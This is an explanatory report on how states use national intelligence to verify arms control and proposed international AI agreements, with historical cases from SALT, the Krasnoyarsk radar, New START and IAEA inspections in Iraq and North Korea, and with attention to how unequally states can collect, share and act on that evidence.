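# National intelligence as evidence in arms control and AI verification, and its unequal distribution among states

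## What is national intelligence in verification, and where can states be unequal?

States that agree to limit a weapon or a dangerous technology usually want to know whether the others are complying. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement, and judging that evidence. The United Nations (2007) panel of government experts on verification treated the judging as an integral part of the process, so a state can have plenty of evidence and still have no say in how it is judged.

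Some of the evidence used to verify an agreement comes from the state under scrutiny, which declares what it has and may let inspectors in. Other evidence comes from the other parties' intelligence services, which photograph the state's territory, intercept its communications, break into its networks and talk to its disaffected officials. Few states can do these things well, so an agreement that relies on intelligence relies on a handful of its members, and the rest have to decide how far to believe them. Parties to nuclear and chemical treaties have faced this problem for decades. Some people now drafting AI agreements face it too, since they expect the same services to look for hidden computing sites.

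### The kinds of intelligence

Intelligence agencies sort what they collect by how they get it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?*, an official US primer, lists six disciplines, of which three matter most for treaties. Imagery intelligence consists of pictures from cameras, radar or other sensors, such as satellite images that analysts use to count missile silos. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and electronic emissions. For example, an antenna near a test range can pick up the readings that a missile transmits to its own engineers in flight, and analysts can use them to estimate how heavy a payload the missile could carry. Human intelligence comes from agents, defectors and other people with inside knowledge, such as a technician who tells a foreign embassy about a hidden workshop.

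Cyber intelligence is information that a state gets by entering another party's computers or networks, such as a copy of a ministry's order for AI chips taken from its mail server. The primer mentions cyber intelligence as a mission of the agencies but does not include it in its list of disciplines.

Treaties use the term national technical means (NTM) for a state's own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites and antennas, when used to check an agreement. The term traditionally excludes informants, but writers on AI have broadened it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes cyber capabilities in its definition. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) goes further and counts anything a state can do without the suspect's consent, including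 rewarding whistleblowers and studying customs records and bank transfers. The definition matters because arms control treaties commonly forbid parties to interfere with each other's NTM. Read literally, the draft by Scher and colleagues would extend that protection to hacking that complies with international law.

### Two rivals, or one inspectorate and many states

In the simplest arrangement, two parties check each other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States and Russia rely on their own NTM for most of the information they need. Since the 1980s, their treaties have added data exchanges and on-site inspections to confirm that information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that Soviet objections to inspection had earlier held up agreement, and that the accords of the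 early 1970s relied instead on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and other intelligence.

Each side collects its own intelligence and decides whether the other has cheated, without needing a third body. The US government has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset the threat. This standard allows for the possibility that small violations may go undetected.

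This suits two powers with comparable satellites but does little for a third state that has none. *Verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported that states that could afford sophisticated technical means used them unilaterally. Many other governments found this highly unsatisfactory and wanted an international approach.

The international approach is an inspectorate, a body with its own staff and a legal right to inspect. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safeguards check that states declare their nuclear material and use it peacefully. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how IAEA inspectors check that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. They can test correctness by counting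 and measuring what the state has shown them. To test completeness, meaning that nothing exists anywhere else, they need to know where to look, which is hard to learn from open inspections.

Inspectors can learn where to look from national intelligence. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence agencies and inspectorates have complementary strengths. Agencies are better at finding the first evidence of clandestine activity, while inspectorates have the legitimacy to go on site and confirm or disprove it. According to Baker and colleagues, an inspectorate does not have its own spies because its member states would be exposing themselves to a new intelligence risk, whereas they already tolerate espionage by other states. So the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. Such material, including the documents that Israel seized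 from Iran's nuclear archive, is third-party information, meaning that it comes from neither the state in question nor the inspectorate's own inspections.

### From a first clue to a response

Suppose a satellite photographs a large new building in a remote valley, with its own power line and rows of cooling units on the roof. The state that owns the valley has declared nothing there. If an agreement required it to report such a facility, the building would be an undeclared site. The picture is still what *How the IC Works*, an introduction to the US intelligence agencies, calls raw intelligence, meaning that nobody has thoroughly examined it yet.

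Analysts next look for corroboration, which means checking the claim against evidence that does not depend on the claim's source. Independence is hard to establish, since three friendly services may all be repeating one defector's story. An agency that shares intelligence with an inspectorate may also withhold its sources and methods, the people and techniques behind the intelligence, for fear of losing them. The inspectorate then has to find its own supporting evidence, perhaps in commercial satellite images or trade records.

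Baker and colleagues would first ask the state itself for clarification, since some anomalies have innocent explanations, and move to a focused investigation if the answer does not satisfy. Entering a site that the state never declared usually requires a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at the request of another member state. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for such inspections at short notice, anywhere, with no right of refusal. The IAEA can call for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but the United Nations panel observed that in practice it needs the state's consent. The panel also noted that a member must be willing to request a challenge inspection, and that inspectors must learn the location in time, reach it before the owner clears it out, and get enough access to take samples, interview staff and read documents. States use these inspections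 routinely in some regimes and hardly ever in others.

After the visit, someone has to judge whether the state complied. The United Nations panel gave member states the ultimate responsibility for this judgment, even where an inspectorate has a mandate to verify compliance. Member states must also consider whether a breach was deliberate. If a state misread its obligations, the panel recommended advice and practical help. For a deliberate and threatening breach, it listed responses ranging from demands for assurances, through diplomacy, to coercive measures by the UN Security Council. For AI, Baker and colleagues add an emergency option: the other parties could demand that the suspected state switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation, though the economic cost would be high.

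Evidence can be strong enough to justify a visit but far too weak to prove a violation. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 out of 1,000 buildings like the one in the valley hide a violation, and that the suspicious pattern of power and cooling appears at 90 percent of those 20 and 10 percent of the rest. The pattern would flag 18 buildings with violations and 98 without, so a flagged building would have about a 16 percent chance of hiding one. That is ample reason to inspect the building but nowhere near enough to justify sanctions. A second clue with the same error rates would raise the chance to about 62 percent if it came from an independent source, but would leave it at 16 percent if it merely repeated the first.

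Analysts seldom have such precise rates, but they do face this ambiguity. Scher and Thiergart judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other data centre.

A mistaken visit also does less harm than a mistaken verdict. A needless visit wastes the inspectors' time and exposes some of the host's secrets, but it also produces fresh evidence, which tends to correct the original error. A false verdict can lead to sanctions or military force. The accused state can show inspectors around an innocent building, but it can hardly rebut a secret report from a source it does not know.

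Visits can also mislead in the other direction, since an empty hall proves little if the owner had weeks to empty it. Baker and colleagues point out that if a state refuses entry, the parties could presume a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal as a procedural violation. The procedural route looks safer because it lets them penalise obstruction without claiming to know what the building contained.

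### What an AI agreement might limit

As far as the public record shows, states have not yet concluded a verified agreement on AI, so any list of what to verify has to come from proposals. Wasil and colleagues focused on two possible violations, unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs (the long computations that produce or improve an AI model). Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, drafted a full treaty that covers more. Its parties would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and move every sizeable cluster of chips into monitored data centres. They would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, monitor those above 10²², and restrict research into better training methods and better chips.

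Some of these targets are easier to see than others. A big data centre is a building with a large electricity supply, while a forbidden line of research may need only a few people and ordinary computers. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the parties to an agreement would very likely know about the large clusters, but a violator might still keep small ones secret.

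Proposals measure the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip, because chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be useful. Scher and colleagues define the unit as 989 trillion operations per second at a standard numerical precision, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Under their draft, any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At full theoretical speed, sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Training commonly achieves around half that speed, so in practice both times would double.

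The 16-chip limit is tiny compared with the world's supply. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so a 16-chip cluster was about one millionth of it. The stock has grown quickly since. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Broadcom alone had shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of one chip family in a single quarter.

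### Four points of inequality

States can be unequal at four points between the first clue and the verdict: what they can collect, what others show them, whether they can start an inspection, and whether they have a say in the verdict. A state may be strong at one point and weak at another, and a reform that helps with one may not change the others.

States are most obviously unequal in their ability to collect intelligence. A state without reconnaissance satellites or agents abroad is unlikely to find the first clue about a hidden site on another continent, although commercial imagery has given more governments some evidence to use. Baker and colleagues accept that verification by intelligence may not be equally feasible for everyone, and suggest that weaker states could rely on stronger ones. In an agreement that included the United States and China, a third party might trust each to catch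 the other's violations, because each would have its own reasons to try. This is sensible, but it doesn't protect the third party if both powers choose to overlook the same violation, and it helps less against a breach by a strong state's ally.

States can also have unequal access to intelligence that others have collected. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues explicitly requires its technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates. The clause names no other party. Even an inspectorate willing to share with other states might be unable to, because intelligence services commonly share material on condition that the recipient passes it to nobody else without permission.

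The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member the right to request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Under the AI draft, any party could also request an inspection, but it would go ahead only by consensus of an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. Either of them could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, while a state outside the council could not. The right to request an inspection is also of little use to a government that does not know which building to name.

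The last point at which states can be unequal is the verdict on compliance. In a treaty between two rivals, each side judges the other. Under the AI draft, any party could raise a concern, the accused would have five days to clarify, and an unresolved dispute could go to the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power on the grounds that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They expect the council to admit other influential states in time. This may be the best bargain available, but a seat on the council would not by itself make a new member equal to the founders, because a vote on compliance means less to a state that has seen only the accuser's summary of the evidence.

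## How do two rivals check a treaty with their own intelligence?

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement set a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for those missiles. Neither agreement let inspectors in, so each side had to rely on its own national technical means (NTM).

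### The bargain of 1972

Article XII of the ABM Treaty (1972) has three paragraphs, which Article V of the Interim Agreement repeats almost word for word. Each party uses its own national technical means (NTM) to check compliance, in a manner consistent with international law. Neither may interfere with the other's NTM or deliberately conceal things in a way that impedes verification, although neither has to change its existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul. A shipyard could therefore keep a roof it had always worked under, but putting up a new one to hide submarines would be a breach. The American delegation evidently worried about such cases, because six days before signing it stated for the record that it attached importance to the concealment clause as it applied to the fitting out and berthing of submarines.

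Neither text lists the means it protects. American spy satellites were still secret, and officials in Washington feared that discussing them openly would disturb Moscow. Even so, Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent of openly accepting national technical means (NTM) and banning interference with them. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty and the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues both contain versions of the clause.

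The two sides set up a Standing Consultative Commission for disputes, where they could raise ambiguous situations and volunteer information, but it had no power to make rulings. A paper in the CIA's archive on verifying SALT II, the treaty that followed in 1979, said the purpose of verification was to protect the country, not to win legal points. A government whose concerns were not resolved could withdraw on six months' notice or refuse to sign the next treaty.

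### Limiting what a satellite can count

The Interim Agreement limited launchers because they are easy to count. A missile can be hidden in a shed, but a silo is large, takes a long time to build, and can't be moved. The commentary published with the agreement lists 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States and an "estimated" 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including those under construction. The parties also agreed not to increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent, since a larger silo could hold a larger missile.

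The freeze did not cover mobile launchers. The United States wanted to ban them because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused, and the Americans settled for a unilateral statement that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The limits of satellite photography therefore partly determined what the agreement covered.

The negotiators of the SALT II treaty (1979) went further and wrote rules to make weapons easier to identify from above. Once a party had tested a type of launcher with a missile carrying several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted as holding such a missile. Aircraft that looked like heavy bombers were left out of the count only if they had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that they could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to add such features to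 31 tanker aircraft within six months of the treaty's entry into force. Both sides agreed not to cover silos with shelters that would impede verification. They also exchanged totals for each category of weapon, so each could compare its own count with the other's declaration.

These rules did not help verify the contents of a closed silo. The United States had tested its Minuteman III missile with seven warheads but had deployed it with no more than three. It promised to keep to three, but photographs could not confirm that it did.

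### The fight over telemetry

SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. An existing missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight of the payload) changed by more than 5 percent. A camera can measure length, but weight has to be worked out from telemetry, the missile's in-flight readings.

In principle, analysts can calculate the payload's mass from the missile's thrust and acceleration. Suppose an upper stage's engine is producing 200,000 newtons of thrust when its fuel runs out, and analysts measure an acceleration of 25 metres per second squared. Dividing thrust by acceleration gives a total mass of 8,000 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 4,000 kilograms, the payload weighs the other 4,000. The permitted change of 5 percent in that payload is only 200 kilograms, and an error of 2.5 percent in the thrust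 or the acceleration would be just as large. Analysts therefore needed accurate readings, and encryption could deny them any readings.

In December 1978 the Soviet Union encrypted data from a test of its heaviest missile, the SS-18, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was meeting Soviet officials about the treaty, according to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press report in the CIA's archive. The CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, urged a firm stance. Some officials thought he was exaggerating the importance of the data and setting back the treaty, according to another report in the archive, *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*.

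The negotiators agreed on a compromise that let each side encrypt its telemetry except where doing so impeded verification. But to show that encryption had impeded verification, the Americans would have had to say which readings they needed and could no longer get, which would have revealed which ones they had been intercepting. A participant in the talks who opposed the treaty called the concession a "Catch 22" in the US Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Engineer Memoirs*.

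The Soviet side seems to have understood that a detailed complaint could reveal what the Americans were able to monitor. When American officials later complained about encryption on a test of the SS-25 missile, a Soviet commissioner denied the charge and added that neither side had strict obligations under SALT II, which never entered into force. According to a press account in the CIA archive, the commissioner then asked the Americans to specify the parameters, trying to learn what they could monitor.

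START I, the 1991 strategic arms treaty, dealt with this by requiring each side to hand over the data. Its telemetry protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, required the country that conducted a flight test to provide tapes of the readings through diplomatic channels within 50 days. *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith, 2020) lists the ban on encryption and the full exchange of recordings among the most important advances of the period. A government could now complain about a missing tape without revealing anything about its antennas.

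### Inspectors and advance notices

By then the two sides had also begun to admit each other's inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and inspections began the next year. The Arms Control Association's *New START* describes an American team inspecting a Soviet missile base on the day a Soviet team landed at Travis Air Force Base in California. Monitors also watched the gates of missile plants at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Mobile missiles are hard to follow once they disperse, so it made sense to count them as they left the factory.

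New START, which entered into force in 2011, dropped the permanent watch at Votkinsk. Russia instead had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, which gave the United States time to look by satellite. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* judged that these notices, together with data exchanges and inspections, would reveal any militarily significant breach, while Smith thought the new treaty should have built on the continuous watch. Smith is right that notices can't reveal a missile that leaves without one. But the duty to give notice makes chance sightings more useful, because a new missile seen on a railway wagon, which would otherwise prove nothing, is a violation if Russia did not announce it.

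New START also changed how the parties counted warheads. Earlier treaties assigned each type of missile the number of warheads it could carry, judged partly from flight tests. Under New START, each side declared the number actually on each missile. This made the count more accurate, but inspectors had to check it on site. A State Department summary in the University of North Texas web archive describes up to 18 inspections a year, a unique number on each missile and bomber, and a yearly exchange of some telemetry, which mattered less than under earlier treaties.

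The inspections worked by sampling. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than Russia had declared, and American inspectors checked one missile at random on each of ten visits a year, they would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one false declaration in the first year and 88 percent within two. Those are good odds, but inspectors can't find false declarations this way if the visits stop.

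### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a large radar deep inside it might help guide interceptors for a nationwide defence. In July 1983 an American satellite detected one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* put it almost 3,000 miles from the Soviet Union's north-east border. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, it had been under construction for several years before the satellite detected it, although it stood ten storeys high.

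The satellite showed where the radar was and which way it faced. Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. This was a clever answer because one of the agreed statements published with the 1972 accords exempted space-tracking radars from a limit on large installations. The two sides were now arguing about the radar's purpose, which a photograph does not show directly. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists said the dispute ultimately depended on how one interpreted Soviet intent.

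The radar's design was better evidence. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, says the radar was essentially identical to ones the Soviets acknowledged were for detecting missiles, and poorly suited to tracking satellites. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, describes an internal CIA report that by June 1986 had correctly concluded that the radar would close a gap in early-warning coverage, and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to be near transport and save money. That breached the treaty, but it was a much more mundane violation than the nationwide missile defence that American critics were warning about.

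Soviet officials privately agreed that the radar was a breach. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, wrote in a memo now in the National Security Archive that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inward. The Soviet government took almost three more years to say so in public.

The two sides spent most of that time bargaining. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who was campaigning against Soviet military secrecy, brought a group of American members of Congress and journalists to the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. In October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. (The *Los Angeles Times* dates the halt to October 1988.) Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantlement. In November five senior Soviet officials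 advised seeking something in return. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility" reported that in July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if Washington would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years.

The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while the radar stood. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Hoffman finds this dubious, since Shevardnadze had signed the officials' memo two years earlier.

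The Krasnoyarsk radar was a nearly ideal case for verification by national intelligence, because it was enormous and immobile, and the rule concerned its location and direction. American intelligence still found it late and needed three more years to establish its purpose. The radar was dismantled because Moscow wanted a new treaty and had leaders more willing to admit mistakes, not because of the intelligence.

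### The dispute over test yields

The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests was never resolved as clearly. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited each side's weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1984 the Reagan administration said that several Soviet tests had likely violated it. The Federation of American Scientists thought the evidence "shaky at best".

American analysts estimated the size of a Soviet test from seismographs far away. A seismograph records how strongly the ground shakes, and the analyst converts that into a yield with a formula of roughly this form:

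magnitude = a + 0.8 × log₁₀(yield)

The constant *a* depends on the rock at the test site. Hard rock passes on more of the shock than soft or porous rock, so the same bomb can produce a larger signal in hard rock. American analysts knew the rock at their test site in Nevada far better than the rock at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. If the true value of *a* at Semipalatinsk was 0.3 higher than they assumed, a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 356 kilotons.

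Adding more seismographs at a distance would not have corrected this error, because the estimates from every station would have relied on the same mistaken assumption about the rock and so could not corroborate one another. The parties also had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, so even an accurate reading a little above 150 kilotons would not have proved a violation.

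The remedy was information from the test sites. Under the treaty, each side was to supply geological data and the yields of some past tests for calibration, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, partly because the two governments could not agree on how to verify it. The United States was reluctant to ratify a treaty it could not verify, but it would not receive the data that would help verify it until the treaty was ratified.

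Private scientists were the first to gain access. In July 1986 a team led by Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, began setting up monitoring equipment near Semipalatinsk, on condition that it would switch the equipment off if Soviet testing resumed. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments held a joint experiment in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. They ratified the treaty two years later.

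### Did it work because the two sides were equal?

Parity only partly explains this system, because the two powers were less equal than the treaty texts suggested. Both had good satellites, so each could monitor the other without outside help. A promise not to interfere with satellites is worth most to a country that has them, and each side could retaliate in kind if the other broke it.

Soviet analysts could learn a great deal about American forces from congressional hearings and newspapers, while American analysts had to photograph what Moscow kept secret. Openness therefore required the Soviet side to give up more secrecy. Russia also relied on mobile intercontinental missiles, which the United States did not field, so the rules on tracking them applied mainly to Russia. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) predicted that Moscow would not regard even reciprocal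 obligations as an equal burden.

Better collection did not always produce better knowledge. In 1985 the Pentagon published a claim that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers capable of attacking satellites. In 1987 Velikhov wanted to invite Americans to see the site at Sary Shagan, but Central Committee staff objected that the visitors would realise how old the equipment was. When a group visited in July 1989, it found lasers equivalent to ones that Western industry could easily buy. Soviet secrecy had hidden this weakness, and satellites had not revealed it.

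Both sides probably accepted the bargain of 1972 because they had comparable means of checking it, but this does much less to explain how disputes ended. The Americans got the Krasnoyarsk radar condemned because they could withhold a treaty that Moscow wanted. A country with equally good satellites but nothing to withhold might only have been able to complain for those six years.

Third states had no seat on the consultative commission and no right to the telemetry tapes, notices or inspections. During the Krasnoyarsk dispute, a government without its own reconnaissance satellites had to choose between an American accusation and a Soviet denial. The CIA report that correctly identified the radar's purpose stayed classified until 2000. Nuclear tests were the main exception, since any country can run a seismograph. But a neutral state that recorded a Soviet explosion still had to guess at the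 rock under Semipalatinsk to estimate the yield.

### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, though its verification had stopped long before. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* reports that both sides halted inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and that Russia rejected American efforts to restart them in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to keep to the limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors.

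Those last years show fairly precisely what intelligence can do without cooperation. The State Department detected no Russian breakout from the treaty's central limits, but in three consecutive annual reports it said that, without inspections, it could not confirm that Russia had kept to the warhead limit. The United States could still watch silos and submarines with some of the best satellites in the world, but the satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried.

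The treaty's expiry also ended each side's promise not to interfere with the other's NTM. Michael Elliott represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), he expects intelligence estimates to widen from narrow figures to broad ranges, which would lead commanders to ask for more weapons. The same article warns that if an early-warning satellite now goes blind, analysts could suspect an attack is under way.

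Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year, but Donald Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The offer covered the numerical limits but not inspections, so it would have done little for verification. In August 2026 a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries had no dialogue under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

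For now, each side watches the other mainly with its own satellites and other intelligence, helped by the missile launch notifications they still exchange. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes something between this and New START. The parties would restore that treaty's limits, data exchanges and ban on interference, and would display their weapons for each other's satellites to count. This would bring back much of the SALT II approach with far better cameras, but each side would still have to agree to open up what the cameras cannot see into.

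## How does the IAEA take in and act on intelligence from its member states?

IAEA inspectors can enter buildings that a satellite can only photograph from above, but for the agency's first three decades they mostly visited buildings that states had declared, where they checked nuclear material against the state's own records. Hibbs (2015) writes in *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* that the IAEA relied almost exclusively on this accounting until after the 1991 Gulf War.

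### Iraq and the turn of 1991

After the war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had built a huge secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared material. Much of the secret work took place where inspectors had no routine access. Iraq had also exploited a loophole that exempted the earliest stages of uranium processing from routine declaration and inspection.

The inspectors got into the undeclared sites only because the UN Security Council backed them, and they relied heavily on outside information about where to go. Maslov and Ustinov (2020), two Russian diplomats writing in a personal capacity, describe in *IAEA Verification Activities* how the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, addressed the Board of Governors, the group of member states that takes the agency's main decisions, in December 1991. Blix told the Board that an agency working only with what Iraq provided would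 have been a "paper tiger". He wanted the IAEA to examine any information it could get, including material from national intelligence services. He said that suppliers might have ulterior motives and that it would be a mistake to rely on them unconditionally, but a bigger mistake to ignore them.

Blix proposed a unit of two specialists who would report directly to him. They would receive intelligence from member states, analyse it and advise him whether to use it. The IAEA could then ask the state concerned for an explanation before doing anything else. Western governments supported the plan, while many developing countries feared an agency that relied on other countries' intelligence.

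In a compromise in February 1992, the Board confirmed that the IAEA had to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, and that it had a right of access to additional information and locations. But the Board did not take up Blix's call for members to hand over what they knew about violations. The IAEA's staff therefore had a duty they could hardly carry out without intelligence, and no agreed rules for receiving it. Even so, Blix told the Board in May 1993 that they were already collecting and analysing information from member states.

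### The legal basis

The IAEA's authority to use intelligence comes from several texts, none of which sets out a procedure for handling it. Its Statute directs it to run safeguards against military use. Under Article VIII, members should make available whatever information they judge helpful. Article XII provides for reporting non-compliance to the Security Council.

The IAEA's duty to look for hidden sites comes from the comprehensive safeguards agreements that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires of states without nuclear weapons. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), a report on Iran, cites the Board's repeated view that the agreements' standard text authorises and requires the agency to check for undeclared activities. Iran has disputed this. If Iran were right, the IAEA would have little reason to ask for intelligence about undeclared sites.

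These agreements also let the IAEA request special inspections when the information it has from a state is inadequate. Hibbs says the IAEA largely avoided them because governments regarded them as confrontational.

The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997, was meant to make such access more routine. A state that accepts it must declare much more about its nuclear industry and research, and inspectors get "complementary access" to places beyond its declared facilities. This makes a tip easier to follow up, because inspectors can ask to visit a workshop without invoking a procedure that sounds like an accusation. But the Protocol is voluntary, sets no deadline for answering the IAEA's questions and gives inspectors no right to interview people. IAEA staff also wanted it to require states to declare work on the weapon itself, such as detonators, but the final text left this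 out.

Acton notes that arms control agreements generally allow states to share intelligence with inspectorates, although the practice is controversial. Maslov and Ustinov criticise how the IAEA handles third-party information, but even they accept that nobody now directly disputes the agency's right to analyse it. The arguments are about what the agency does with that information.

### North Korea, 1992–93

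North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992, two months after the Board's compromise. In May it declared its nuclear material, including a small amount of plutonium. It said it had separated this plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the radioactive waste that such separation leaves behind. Blix briefed the Security Council on the results the following April (IAEA, 1993). The waste's isotopic composition, or mix of atoms of different weights, implied plutonium that North Korea had not declared. The declared plutonium, in turn, implied waste that North Korea had not shown. The analyses also suggested several rounds of separation instead of one. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that did not match. A bomb takes kilograms of plutonium, and the samples could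 not show whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

North Korea had voluntarily let the inspectors take these samples. IAEA veterans recall in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American government laboratory PNNL, that the North Koreans did not know how powerful the new sampling techniques were. The IAEA had only just acquired these techniques, because of Iraq.

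The best thing to look for was the missing waste. By Blix's figures, separating a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, some four million times the volume of the metal itself. Eight kilograms, the amount the IAEA uses as its yardstick for one bomb, would fit in a large mug but would leave 1,600 cubic metres of waste.

Blix told the Security Council that information about possible waste sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex had come from a third party, but he did not say that it was the United States. In September 1992 North Korea let two IAEA officials visit one of the buildings. They saw some military equipment in what their hosts described as a one-storey building. But satellite pictures taken during construction had shown a lower storey, since hidden under landscaping, whose layout strongly suggested a waste store.

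More pictures, taken that autumn, showed a second site being covered with earth. The road to it disappeared, and trees and shrubs appeared on top. The site's layout closely resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that inspectors knew well. According to the veterans, Russia had supplied both.

The samples showed that something was missing, and the pictures showed two likely hiding places, but neither showed what those places contained. The case for an inspection was so strong because the Board did not have to rely on American intelligence for the first sign that the declaration was wrong. That sign came from samples the inspectors had taken themselves. The IAEA also dropped a suspicion in September, when the same two officials visited another site and decided it had nothing to do with nuclear work.

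The IAEA had never demanded a special inspection at an undeclared site, so Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought would be less dramatic. North Korea replied that the two sites were military, not nuclear. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea again refused access. Later that month his staff showed the satellite pictures to the Board in a closed session, the first time the Board had seen such a presentation about a particular country. Without a vote, the Board called on North Korea to open the sites.

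On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement, as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993) records.

The Board could condemn North Korea for refusing access, so it never had to decide what lay under the trees. But the refusal kept inspectors from taking the samples that might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had.

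### From the supplier to the Board

In *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, quotes two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, on how tips arrive. A member state usually gives its material, on paper or as electronic files, to a special assistant in the Director General's office or to the head of the safeguards department. It may instead invite IAEA officials to a closed briefing at its embassy. The briefing is presumably the safest option for the state, because nothing has to leave the building, but it gives analysts little to re-examine later.

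Member states that give the IAEA intelligence often attach conditions. Rauf told Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that these suppliers may forbid the agency to share the material with the accused state and often insist that it keep their identity secret.

The IAEA then vets the information. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains that a group of staff evaluates each state that has a safeguards agreement. The group looks for inconsistencies among the state's declarations, the inspectors' findings, published sources and anything from third parties. If the IAEA received a tip that a pump factory was secretly making parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, the group could look for orders of special steel in trade data, check whether the factory's engineers had published on centrifuges,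 and ask whether inspectors had ever found stray uranium particles nearby. These checks could show whether the tip fits what the IAEA already knows, but they wouldn't prove it.

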